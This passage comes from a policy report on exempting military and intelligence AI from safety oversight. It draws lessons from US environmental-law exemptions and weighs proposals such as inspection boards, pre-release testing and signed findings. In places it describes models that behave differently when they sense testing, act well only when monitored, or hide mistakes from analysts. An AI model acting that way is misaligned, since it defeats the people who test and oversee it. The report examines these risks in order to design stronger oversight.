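
An exempt programme would lose most of the help that outsiders provide. METR could test the agency's monitoring only if the agency invited it and METR's researchers had clearances. AISI could not include the agency's model in a published comparison with other models. A forum writer could not point out that the agency had measured test awareness but not its effects.

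Civilian users would also lose a source of warnings about faults. The risk of misalignment does not depend on a model's purpose, so a fault the agency finds may also exist in the commercial version. OpenAI and Anthropic can read AISI's findings and check their own models. But if the agency were the first to discover that a model invented sources, and it classified the finding, the developer might never hear of it, and a hospital using the same model to rank emergency patients would have no warning.

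## What national-security exemptions in US environmental law show

US environmental law has included national-security exemptions for about half a century, far longer than AI law has. Since the 1970s, Congress has required military bases to follow the same pollution rules as private factories, but has let the president exempt a particular base for a limited time. Most of the AI rules described so far instead exclude military and intelligence work from the start. The environmental record shows whether time limits end exemptions in practice and how far secrecy can weaken a law that still applies.

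### The federal-facility clauses

The Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), which governs hazardous waste, contain almost the same clause. Each requires federal agencies to obey federal, state and local pollution rules to the same extent as a private company. The president can exempt a facility by determining that this is in the "paramount interest of the United States", a phrase the statutes do not define.

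The Endangered Species Act bars federal agencies from approving projects likely to jeopardise a protected species, but a committee of senior officials, nicknamed the "God Squad", can exempt a project. Under section 7(j), the committee must grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. The table draws on the statutes and on the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions for Military Activities in Federal Environmental Laws* (2002).

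| Clause | Who decides | Test | Duration | Renewal | Report to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, section 118 | President | Paramount interest of the United States | Up to one year | One year at a time, after a new determination | Every January, until 2000 |
| Clean Water Act, section 313 | President | Same | Up to one year | Same | Every January |
| RCRA, section 6001 | President | Same | Up to one year | Same | Every January, until 2000 |
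| Clean Air Act, section 112(i)(4), on toxic air pollutants | President | Technology to meet the standard is unavailable, and national security interest | Up to two years | Two years at a time | For each exemption |
| Endangered Species Act, section 7(j) | Secretary of Defense; the committee must agree | "Necessary for reasons of national security" | No limit | Not needed | None specified |

Sections 118, 313 and 6001 cover only the executive branch's own facilities. Section 112(i)(4) also covers private plants, and section 7(j) covers private projects that need federal approval.

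A 1995 law to reduce paperwork ended two of the January reports. In the Senate debate, published on GovInfo, Senator Levin described its targets as "outdated or unnecessary" reports, and the law also set an end date for many regular ones. Notes in the U.S. Code give 15 May 2000 as the end date for the RCRA and Clean Air Act reports. The U.S. Code (2014) has no such note for the Clean Water Act. The president's power to grant exemptions has no end date, so in two of the three statutes the power remains without the reporting safeguard.

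### Burning waste at Groom Lake

Former workers at a secret air base near Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51, said that throughout the 1980s the Air Force and its contractors emptied drums of toxic waste into trenches the size of football fields, doused it with jet fuel and set it on fire. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won’t review “state secrets” privilege in ‘Area 51’ case* (1998) reports that Robert Frost, a sheet-metal worker, died in 1990 of a liver disease associated with exposure to chemical smoke. Wally Kasza, another sheet-metal worker, and several colleagues sought legal help in 1994 to find out what they had breathed, because they had painful, bleeding skin lesions and their doctors needed to know the cause. Kasza later died of cancer.

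The two widows brought separate lawsuits under RCRA, joined by workers who stayed anonymous. Helen Frost sued the Air Force for burning and storing waste illegally and for failing to report it. Stella Kasza sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had a duty to inspect the base and publish the results. The Ninth Circuit decided both appeals in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998).

In the Frost case, the Air Force withheld almost everything that Frost's lawyers asked for. The Secretary of the Air Force claimed the state secrets privilege for several categories of information, including "security sensitive environmental data". The trial judge read classified statements in private and upheld the claim, although he found that Frost had a compelling need for the evidence. Without it, she could not prove that the base had ever held any hazardous waste, so she lost without a trial.

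Frost argued that it was absurd to treat the mere presence of waste as a state secret. The courts accepted the government's "mosaic" theory, under which harmless facts can reveal a secret when an adversary combines them. The theory has some force here, since chemicals in a waste pit could show what a secret aircraft is made of. But it sets no obvious limit on what can be kept secret, because almost any fact could be part of some mosaic.

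The Kasza case achieved more. After Kasza sued, EPA staff inspected the base between December 1994 and March 1995, the Air Force supplied an inventory of its waste, and Nevada officials with clearances received the inspection report. The EPA and the Air Force also signed an agreement on future compliance. The judge then ruled that RCRA made no exception for classified information, so the EPA had to publish the reports unless the president exempted the base.

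In 1995, President Clinton granted an exemption from the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) that lifted only requirements that would disclose classified information to unauthorised people. The rules on handling waste still applied. President Carter had gone much further in 1980, when he exempted Fort Allen, a base in Puerto Rico, entirely from RCRA and other environmental laws.

The Ninth Circuit ruled for the government on both main claims in January 1998, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November. One appeals judge, Wallace Tashima, would have relied on the presidential exemption alone, because Congress had required the president to grant it himself, renew it every year and notify Congress. But the majority held that the government could also use the state secrets privilege, which a department head can claim and never has to renew. An agency with both options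 has little reason to choose the one with more conditions.

### Whether the yearly exemption became permanent

Clinton's exemption could last only a year, but he and his successor, George W. Bush, kept renewing it. Clinton's 1996 renewal (GovInfo) and 1999 renewal (Federal Register, 1999) use nearly the same sentences. Bush used the same wording in 2001 (GovInfo) and renewed the exemption again in 2002 (White House, 2002).

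In practice, the exemption had become close to permanent, and the repeated wording gives little sign that anyone reconsidered it. In each renewal, the government even denied that it needed the exemption, by stating that the exemption did not imply that RCRA would otherwise require disclosure of classified information. It had made the same argument on appeal. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Toxic data at Area 51 ruled confidential*, the court left the question open because Clinton's exemption had already ended that dispute.

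The renewals still had some value. The government had repeatedly refused to acknowledge the base, but each renewal was a public document that gave the base's location and the law from which the president was exempting it. The exemption also stayed narrow, as none of the renewals extended it from disclosure to the handling of waste.

### A duty that nobody outside could enforce

Cleared inspectors could check the waste at Groom Lake, but nobody outside the Navy could check anything in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). The Navy had built ammunition bunkers in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons, but would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store any there. A peace group demanded an environmental impact statement, which the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires for major federal projects.

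The Supreme Court held that the act still applied to the Navy. If the Navy planned to store nuclear weapons in the bunkers, it had to assess the environmental risks, though it could keep the assessment secret. But the plan was also secret, so no court could establish whether the Navy had to write an assessment or had written a good one. The Court concluded that the Navy's compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny". A law that required intelligence agencies to test their AI models could fail in the same way if it gave no cleared outsider a right to see the tests.

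Courts may also let a project continue despite finding a likely violation. The Congressional Research Service recounts that a federal appeals court held in 1971 that NEPA applied to an underground nuclear test. The court had serious questions about the impact statement but refused to stop the test, citing national security and foreign policy.

### Naval sonar and an exemption that ended

The Navy uses mid-frequency sonar to find quiet submarines, but the sound can harm whales. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)* (2008), in June 2006 the Secretary of Defense exempted certain sonar exercises from the Marine Mammal Protection Act for six months, and in January 2007 he exempted them for another two years. In January 2008, President Bush exempted the Navy's exercises from a coastal protection law, and a White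 House council approved "alternative arrangements" under the National Environmental Policy Act.

These measures did not end a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, over Navy sonar exercises off southern California. The lower courts had ordered the Navy to take precautions. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted the two that the Navy was still contesting, one of which would have made crews switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Court relied on sworn statements from senior officers about why crews needed realistic practice. It did not decide whether the Navy had complied with NEPA, and the uncontested precautions stayed in place.

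The Secretary did not renew the two-year exemption when it expired in January 2009. The Navy had asked for the time to prepare a plan for full compliance. By then, fisheries regulators had begun to issue ordinary permits for its main training areas. While the exemption was in force, a House committee told the Navy to estimate how many animals it injured or killed and how much the exemption improved readiness.

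The Navy could use its two years to come into compliance, whereas the secrets at Groom Lake were just as secret a year later. These two cases suggest, but cannot prove, that an end date works best when the exempt agency has work it can finish by then. An AI exemption that gave an agency a year to build a secure testing facility would resemble the sonar case, while one that protected the agency's sources and methods would resemble Groom Lake.

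### The move towards standing exemptions

In the early 2000s, the Pentagon asked Congress for broader exemptions from six environmental laws. It argued that requesting exemptions case by case was onerous for exercises on hundreds of bases, and that the exemptions' short time limits did not suit continuous training. Opponents quoted in Earthjustice's *Defense Department Attempts To Sidestep Vital Environmental Laws* replied that many of the laws already let the Pentagon ask for waivers.

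Congress agreed to changes in three of the laws, all of which protect wildlife:

- The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2003 exempted training from the ban on accidentally killing migratory birds while officials wrote permanent rules. The 2007 rules allow such killing if the armed forces limit significant harm to a species, and the Secretary of the Interior can withdraw the permission.
- The act for fiscal 2004 let the Secretary of the Interior leave military land out of the "critical habitat" of endangered species, after finding in writing that the base's own conservation plan benefits the species.
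- The same act raised the level of evidence needed to show that military training harasses marine mammals, and created the power that the Secretary of Defense later used for sonar.

A standing exemption can have conditions. The habitat clause, for example, applies only where another plan protects the species, which is a kind of equivalence test. The EU AI Act's national-security exclusion has no such test.

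Congress refused the other three requests, which concerned air pollution, solid waste and the clean-up of contaminated sites. Critics feared that these exemptions would endanger people's health and stop states from checking whether contamination was spreading beyond a firing range. The Pentagon kept asking until its proposals for fiscal 2008 and then dropped the requests.

In reports from 2002, 2003 and 2008, GAO found that environmental rules had caused some military training to be cancelled, delayed or changed, but that the Pentagon's data did not show an overall loss of readiness. In the 2008 report, GAO concluded that the Pentagon had not made a "sound" case for the remaining exemptions. It also found no instance in which the bird and habitat exemptions had harmed the environment, though the effects on marine mammals were still unknown. These findings give some support to both critics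 and defenders of the exemptions.

Presidents seem to have rarely used the older case-by-case powers. The Ninth Circuit mentioned only two exemptions under RCRA, for Fort Allen and Groom Lake. Either most bases could comply without much difficulty, or the procedure was too burdensome, as the Pentagon argued. GAO's findings fit the first explanation better.

GAO could study whether environmental rules slowed the military down only because bases had spent decades complying with them. AI laws mostly exempt defence and intelligence agencies from the outset, so auditors will have no comparable record for judging whether testing and reporting would slow those agencies down.

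### National security as a reason to exempt civilian industry

Since 2025, the Trump administration has used national-security exemptions mainly for private industry. Under section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act, the president has exempted 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico from new limits on toxic air pollution, according to *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026). They include coal-fired power stations, copper smelters and chemical factories. About 3.3 million people live within three miles of at least one of these sites.

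Companies could apply for exemptions by email. *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026) describes 3,000 pages of these emails and calls the exemptions unprecedented. Legally, exemptions are still granted case by case, each covering named facilities for two years, but this did not keep their number small.

Some of the security arguments are reasonable. One group of exemptions went to plants that sterilise medical equipment, and a wartime shortage of sterile equipment would be a serious problem. But the statute also requires the president to determine that the technology to meet the standard is unavailable, a factual question that engineers can answer. Sarah Buckley, who defended EPA rules in court as a Justice Department lawyer, now contests the exemptions as executive overreach (Buckley, 2026, in *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions*).

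The two-year limit may also matter less than it seems, because the end of an exemption restores the original rule only if that rule is still in force. Lipton and Joselow report that, after the exemptions were granted, the president's appointees worked to weaken the underlying regulations.

#### The Gulf oil exemption

The Endangered Species Committee met on 31 March 2026 for the first time since 1992 and unanimously granted an Endangered Species Act exemption for federally regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. It was the first exemption sought or granted on national-security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had requested it, writing that lawsuits threatened oil production the country needed for economic stability and geopolitical strength. He added that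 some military bases get fuel directly from Gulf refineries. Committee members generally said they had no power to refuse.

The main species at risk is the Rice's whale, of which about 50 remain. Government biologists concluded in 2025 that ships serving the oil industry were likely to jeopardise its survival, but that the industry could avoid this by detecting whales and slowing down. *Gas, the Gulf, and the “God Squad”* (Calhoun, Bratspies and colleagues, 2026) records a discussion of the decision among legal scholars. Pat Parenteau argued that an exemption has no basis when such an alternative exists. Rebecca Bratspies noted that the committee's meeting lasted 16 minutes, whereas its inquiry into the spotted owl in the 1990s included a four-week hearing.

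The government can answer that section 7(j) overrides the rest of the act and requires the committee to grant the exemption, since it uses the word "shall". This answers complaints about the committee well, because the statute leaves it almost no choice, but it is a weaker defence of Hegseth's own finding. He had to find the exemption "necessary", but oil production in the Gulf was rising at the time. Mark Nevitt, another of the scholars, pointed out that the Navy gave specific evidence about training in *Winter*, while Hegseth relied mainly on economic security. Legal Planet's *Judicial Review of the Hegseth Gambit* (2026) warns that such broad grounds would make virtually anything that affects the national economy a matter of national security.

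The exemption also ended a legal challenge to the biologists' 2025 analysis. In June a federal judge dismissed the case as moot because the exemption had made the analysis irrelevant (Farah (2026), in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). No ruling on the exemption itself appears to be public. In separate cases, however, federal courts rejected the administration's security grounds for halting offshore wind farms, and some judges suggested the government was not acting in good faith (Law360, *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism*).

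### Design choices that mattered

Congress had to state explicitly that environmental rules bound the federal government. The Supreme Court held in *Environmental Protection Agency v. California ex rel. State Water Resources Control Board* (1976) that federal facilities did not need state water permits, because Congress had not clearly required them. Congress amended the clean-air and clean-water clauses the next year to list permits, records and reports, and in 1992 it added fines and EPA enforcement orders to RCRA.

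The U.S. Code's *Control of pollution from Federal facilities* also bars the president from granting exemptions under section 118 from the Clean Air Act's standards for new sources of pollution. The president can exempt a facility for lack of money only if he has asked Congress for the money and Congress has refused. He can exempt whole categories of weapons, vehicles and other "uniquely military" property by regulation, but must reconsider the need every three years.

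| Design choice | Tighter version | Looser version |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule bind the government? | Yes, with permits, reports and fines listed | Only by implication |
| What does the exemption lift? | One requirement, such as publication at Groom Lake | Every requirement, as at Fort Allen |
| Can anyone refuse it? | The president can reject an agency's request | The committee must approve the Secretary's request |
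| What must the official find? | A fact that others can check, such as missing technology | An undefined national interest |
| Are any requirements or reasons off limits? | New-source standards; lack of money | None, as in section 7(j) |
| When does it end? | After one or two years, unless renewed | Never |
| Who hears about it? | Congress, with reasons | Congress, until the reporting duty expires |
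| Who can still inspect? | Cleared federal and state officials | Nobody outside the agency |
| Is there an easier route to the same result? | The exemption is the only route, as Tashima proposed | The agency can claim the state secrets privilege instead |

At Groom Lake, the scope of the exemption and the right to inspect mattered more than the time limit. The time limit changed little, but the duty to handle waste properly remained in force through every renewal, and cleared officials inspected the waste. They began inspecting only after Kasza sued, so her right to go to court helped even though she lost most of her case.

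Even a strict test restrains an official only if somebody can challenge the finding before the exemption expires. The toxic-air exemption in section 112(i)(4) has the most demanding test in the first table, yet a president used it to exempt 202 facilities in under two years.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Pollution spreads beyond the site that produces it, where outsiders can measure it with instruments. Nine months after receiving its exemption, a warehouse near Richmond, Virginia, accidentally released carcinogenic gas that reached the surrounding community. A state can also test the groundwater beside a base without entering the base. The Groom Lake workers had no documents, but they had seen the smoke and had lesions on their skin.

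A model's behaviour usually leaves no such trace. If an intelligence agency's model skips long messages on an isolated network, no instrument outside the building can detect it, and the people its reports affect have no medical symptoms. Outsiders might notice the electricity that a large training run uses, but they could not infer from it what the model had learned. Even when a model acts outside its own network, its victims may not notice, as apparently happened with the breach of the Australian Medicare portal.

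Inspection matters more for AI than for pollution, and is also harder. An EPA inspector can compare a soil sample with a legal limit, but AI evaluators have no agreed limit for deception, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. An agency can also delete a model's training records and earlier versions in minutes, whereas buried waste stays in the ground for a later inspector to find.

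The time limits would need to change too. A military base operates for decades, so a one-year exemption covers a small part of that time. But an agency could train, deploy and replace a frontier model before the exemption first came up for renewal.

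## Proposals to apply safety requirements to national-security AI

Outsiders cannot test a model on a classified network, so oversight of an exempt programme requires someone with a right of access. Few current proposals create that right. The bills in Congress with the strictest testing requirements mostly apply when a company releases a model, so they generally would not cover a model that an agency trains for its own analysts and never releases.

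### The civilian standard, or a written reason

An equivalence rule requires an exempt programme to meet the civilian standard or record why it cannot. In January 2022, President Biden's National Security Memorandum 8 applied this approach to US cybersecurity by requiring agencies to protect national security systems at least as well as civilian ones. An agency head could grant an exception for unusual mission needs, but had to tell the NSA's director why the agency accepted the extra risk. NSPM-12 sets a similar minimum for cybersecurity.

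No bill appears to extend the rule to AI governance, although doing so would take little text. NSPM-11 already calls for consistency with civilian AI rules "to the extent appropriate". If the president replaced that phrase with "meet or exceed", the intelligence agency in the earlier example would have to test its surveillance tool and assess its effects, or have a named official sign a justification for not doing so.

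The main objection to these proposals is that civilian rules don't fit secret work. A hospital can offer a patient an appeal, but an agency can't offer one to a suspected spy without revealing that its software has ranked them highly. An exception procedure can address this by waiving individual practices, so that the agency doesn't have to offer an appeal but still has to test the software.

Equivalence copies the gaps in the civilian rule along with its duties, and this weakness is harder to fix. M-25-21, the civilian directive, requires little incident reporting and no test for deception. An agency could match it completely and still miss the fault in the model that skipped long messages.

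### Limits in defence and intelligence statutes

Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official who defended NSPM-11, wants Congress to put NSPM-11's assurance and accountability mechanisms into the annual defence and intelligence bills, along with money for computing power, skilled staff and independent evaluation. In his joint article with Horowitz, Nguyen argues that the authority to set these limits belongs to Congress, and that a statute would make the government's commitment credible.

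The choice of bill matters because Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than six decades, while separate AI bills tend to stall. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. The Senate committee bill on autonomous weapons, which would require record-keeping and incident reporting, is the closest legislative text to Nguyen's proposal. It covers only weapons, so it would not apply to a model that analyses intelligence. The fiscal 2027 defence act does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, so its final AI provisions are uncertain.

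One objection to setting safety requirements by statute is that a test Congress specified in 2026 could be useless for the models of 2028. Congress can avoid this by specifying in the statute who must test, who sees the results and what happens when a model fails, and leaving the test methods to a technical office.

Michael Horowitz warns that parts of the administration might not feel bound by the rules Congress sets. The dismissal of eighteen inspectors general without the legally required notice supports this concern. Congress has a better tool than a simple order, because it can forbid an agency to spend money on a training run until an independent tester has reported. Officials who knowingly spend money without legal authority can face criminal penalties under the Antideficiency Act, though prosecutors have hardly ever sought them.

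### Examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper that names no author or issuing body, proposes three measures. Civilian, defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each level, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would publish them within six months. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models and check safeguards during development. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would need a documented risk assessment and independent testing before deployment.

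Defence contractors would also have to tell the government about known risks, the limits of their testing and significant incidents. The public text of NSPM-11 permits suppliers to warn an agency about a fault but does not require them to.

The paper's third part would also expose contractors to lawsuits from which existing law can protect them. The main protection comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Supreme Court case about a Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open the escape hatch of his crashed helicopter. The Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

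- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment met them;
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

A company that sells a general-purpose model may struggle to meet the first condition, because nobody specifies what each weight in the model should do. If a court did apply the defence, the third condition would cover only known dangers, so a developer that never looked for deception would have nothing to disclose. The framework would penalise both companies that conceal risks and those that "recklessly disregard warning signs". This gives developers more reason to investigate an odd test result, but not necessarily to run the test in the first place.

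Resident examiners do not guarantee that problems get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it. They had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not forced it to fix them in time. The framework would give examiners full access to facilities and models, but it does not specify whether they could halt a training run.

The examiners would work inside companies, which is a bigger limitation for exempt programmes because they would see a contractor's training but not a model that the Pentagon trained or fine-tuned itself. The paper also does not mention security clearances for them.

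Independent evaluators may be easier to find than they were a year ago. In September 2026, California created state schemes to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, according to Lau and colleagues. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive promised outside evaluators embedded access to the company's systems, and OpenAI's chief executive said he would match the commitment. A state certificate could help an agency decide whom to clear for access to a classified network, though it wouldn't grant that access itself.

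Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the standard for selecting the most capable models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and part of the research organisation MITRE, act as outside assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. It acknowledges that an extra assessor takes time and money, but notes that these centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

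These centres take no money from the developers they would assess, so they are independent of AI companies. But they depend on the Pentagon, so they would be much less independent if they reviewed one of its models.

### Two nuclear precedents

The US government already has a safety body that works inside secret programmes and is independent of the people who run them. For decades, the Energy Department and its predecessors judged the safety of their own nuclear weapons plants. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has five members whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The Board and its staff can enter the plants, read classified design data, summon witnesses and station inspectors on site.

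The Board sends formal recommendations to the Energy Secretary, who must publicly accept or reject them. It cannot fine anyone or close a plant. If the Secretary accepts a recommendation, the department must write a plan and normally carry it out within a year. If the Secretary rejects it and the Board reaffirms it, Congress receives an explanation. If the danger is imminent or severe, the recommendation also goes to the president.

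In 2009 the Board warned that an earthquake and fire at the plutonium building in Los Alamos could expose people outside the site to dangerous doses of radiation. The department accepted the Board's recommendation and strengthened the building. The Board also publishes its site inspectors' regular reports. People living near a bomb plant can read about problems such as a failed fire pump without learning how the bombs work, but no comparable reports exist for classified AI.

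The Board's history also shows how an agency can resist such a body. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that narrowed the Board's access to sites, staff and information. Congress used the defence act for fiscal 2020 to strengthen the access rules, and the department revised its order. In 2025 vacancies left the Board without the quorum it needs to issue formal recommendations.

Congress also excluded the most sensitive part of the work, the safety of the nuclear weapons themselves, from the Board's mandate, although the Board may see information about the weapons when it needs to. An AI board with the same limit could inspect a data centre's locks and power supply but would have no authority over the model.

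Naval Reactors, which is also outside the Board's mandate, is organized differently. This joint office of the Navy and the Energy Department controls the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers from design to disposal. Its director, a four-star admiral, serves for eight years. The office puts its own representatives in shipyards and laboratories, and the director interviews every officer who wants to operate a reactor.

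The Navy reports no reactor accident in more than seventy years of operation. Two nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s, but the Navy did not attribute either loss to a reactor accident. Much of the fleet dates from the Cold War, and its safety record is the best evidence that a secret military programme can maintain strict technical discipline while building quickly.

The organisation that builds the Navy's reactors also judges their safety. The civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new designs but can only advise. This arrangement depends on a culture that few other agencies have copied, and there have been lapses even in the Navy's programme. In 2014 the Navy disclosed that sailors at its reactor training site in Charleston had been cheating on qualification exams, apparently for years.

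For AI, the two designs would catch different failures. An office like Naval Reactors could stop a training run as soon as an engineer noticed that a model behaved well only when monitored. If the office itself wanted the model finished, an outside board could expose the problem but not end the run. Both precedents also rely on measurements, such as how much plutonium can safely be kept in one place, and AI has no equivalent.

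### Government testing before release

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September 2026. The bill would make developers of the most powerful models give the NSA full access before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Jordan Mills, 2026). The agency would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer had complained in June that the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409 "lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

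The bill's requirements apply when a model is released, so they presumably would not cover an agency's own model. Its checks are for misuse, so a model that hid its mistakes from analysts could pass.

U.S. Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, has more detailed public text. A provider would have to give the NSA's AI security centre access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before introducing the model "into interstate or foreign commerce". A provider that failed to do so would have seven days to withdraw the model and grant access. After that, fines would start at $100,000 a day.

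Under these provisions, the NSA would test the model and give the developer security guidance, which the bill calls voluntary, but the agency could not block a release. The bill would also create a risk board with members from several agencies and outside government, all of whom would need top-secret clearances. But the same section preserves each agency's power to deny a member "any specific pieces of classified information", so a cleared expert could serve on the board for three years without ever seeing an intelligence agency's model.

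Warner's wording might cover some contractors. A company that sold a model only to the Pentagon might still be introducing it into interstate commerce, but the Pentagon would not be if it trained the model itself. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, also concerns frontier AI in interstate and foreign commerce, but it addresses development as well as deployment.

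Warner's bill could still help with exempt programmes, because it would let public bodies and private companies voluntarily report AI safety incidents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its definition of an incident covers any event that materially increases the risk of danger to life, health, property or the environment, which could include a near miss. An intelligence agency that found its model inventing sources could warn civilian users this way, if it could do so without revealing secrets.

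The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, proposed by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, senators from opposing parties, would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes participation as mandatory for developers above a computing-power threshold. The department runs national laboratories with classified computers and cleared scientists, so it could test a secret model without moving it far. NSPM-11 has since directed the department to develop AI for national security. It would therefore be testing other developers' models while building its own, much as it once ran weapons plants and judged their safety.

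Opponents of mandatory testing argue that it slows American companies and gives officials a veto over products. Warner's bill addresses the second objection by giving officials no veto. Political progress has still been slow. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles in October that propose a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A month earlier, President Trump had promised that his administration would "not in any way hinder" the industry.

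### Exemptions that somebody signs

Congress could also keep the exemptions but require an official to grant each one. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, suggested in 2023 that Congress regulate high-risk national-security AI much as it regulates covert action, meaning secret operations abroad that the government does not intend to acknowledge.

Under the covert-action statute, the president must approve each operation in a written finding that it is important to national security. The finding cannot authorise an operation retroactively. If there is no time to write one, staff must record the president's decision immediately and write the finding within 48 hours. The president normally tells the intelligence committees before the operation starts, but in extraordinary circumstances may tell only eight congressional leaders.

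For AI, the finding could cover a frontier training run or a use such as choosing targets. It could expire when the run ended or the agency substantially changed the model, which would suit AI better than the one-year limits in environmental law. Someone would then have to read the latest test results before making a new finding.

Intelligence agencies might object that they use too many AI tools for a president to sign for each. The requirement could apply only above a computing-power threshold and to a short list of uses, which would exclude tools such as a newspaper translation program. A greater risk is that findings become routine, as the yearly renewals at Groom Lake did. A signature also shows only that someone took responsibility, so unless the law requires a test report with each request, the president could approve a model that nobody had examined.

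### A European framework or a narrower exclusion

*Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) lists the AI Act's exclusion of purely military systems among the gaps that future action could address. One option is a separate EU framework for military AI. In a non-binding resolution in January 2021, the European Parliament called for humans to keep meaningful control over such systems.

A binding framework would face a legal obstacle because the EU treaties do not allow ordinary legislation under the common foreign and security policy, where defence decisions need every government's agreement. The EU has more freedom to set conditions on its funding. The European Defence Fund regulation denies support to lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over attacks on people, and it requires ethics screening of proposals. The Commission could propose adding requirements to test AI and report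 its failures.

Such conditions would bind only projects that accept the funding. A government could instead pay for the same system from its national budget, and an intelligence service would have little reason to apply.

The other option is to read Article 2(3) of the AI Act narrowly, which the Commission's guidelines already favour. The Commission could ask suppliers to keep a dated record of why a system serves an exclusively military or national-security purpose. A regulator could demand the record if the police later used the system. Governments would object that the Commission was indirectly supervising national security, which the Treaty calls the "sole responsibility" of each member state. The record could stay in the country, which partly answers this objection. But even the narrowest reading leaves systems used only for intelligence outside the Act.

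### Five functions and a crisis

| Proposal | Approval before use | Incident reporting | Inspection by outsiders | Publication | Remedy | When leaders want speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence with US civilian rules | Yes, by the agency itself | Little | Little | Possible for non-sensitive facts | Unlikely | An official can sign an exception the same day |
| Duties in defence and intelligence acts | If Congress requires it | Weapons only in the Senate committee bill | If Congress funds and authorises it | Mostly to committees | No | Holds unless the act allows waivers or officials ignore it |
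| Company examiners and defence standards | Yes, for high-risk missions | Yes, to the government | At companies, not agencies | Hazard levels | Some lawsuits | Examiners are already in place, but their power to stop work is unclear |
| A board like the nuclear one | No | Can investigate | Yes | Yes, without secrets | No | Can warn but not stop |
| Testing before release (Warner's bill) | A test without a veto | Voluntary | By the NSA | A register of public models | No | Misses government models that nobody releases |
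| Signed exemptions | A signature | To a few legislators | No | No | No | Works within 48 hours, perhaps without a test |
| EU funding conditions | For funded projects | Could be added | By screeners | Partly | No | A government can use its own money |

Inspectors already working inside a programme are harder to remove in a crisis than a paperwork requirement is to waive, because a president can sign a waiver quickly, while removing inspectors takes an order that many people would notice. Funding conditions are also durable as long as Congress supports them, though Congress could lift them quickly in a war.

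The nuclear board's record provides little evidence of how an outside board would perform under this kind of pressure. Congress created it as the Cold War was ending, and it has never overseen a wartime rush to build weapons. Naval Reactors did operate under such pressure, which is a reason to give a programme its own safety authority as well as an outside board.

### The case against all of them

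Each proposal adds time before or during a project whose value may depend on being early. If an American model led its Chinese rival by three months, a 21-day review would use up almost a quarter of the lead. A developer could reduce the delay by running the review alongside its own final tests, and examiners who watched the whole training run would need less time at the end. Any problem they found would still cause some delay, as it should.

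The risk of leaks is a harder objection to answer. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit stolen from the NSA, and within weeks other attackers used it in WannaCry, a computer worm that disrupted British hospitals. Warner's bill would give the NSA access to the weights of every new frontier model, so a spy who got into its test centre could steal several companies' work at once. Inspectors could reduce the danger by testing each model on its owner's premises and taking away only their notes, but each person given access would still add to the number of people a foreign intelligence service could bribe.

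Testing could also create false confidence. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a commander might trust a certified model more than its behaviour in use would justify. An agency's private tests are equally affected, but outside examiners would have less reason to accept a reassuring result.

The strongest objection is that rivals accept no such limits. If Beijing promised to test its military models, no inspector could verify that it had done so. On this view, a safety rule that binds only democracies gives an advantage to states without one.

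The history of nuclear submarines is some evidence that strict safety requirements need not put a military at a disadvantage. The Soviet navy rushed its first nuclear missile submarine, K-19, into service, and in July 1961 a reactor on board lost its coolant at sea. Eight men died of radiation within weeks. The American fleet had stricter reactor safety and did not lose the competition because of it. A misaligned model would likewise harm the armed force that relied on it before it harmed anyone else, so careful testing is partly in that force's own interest.

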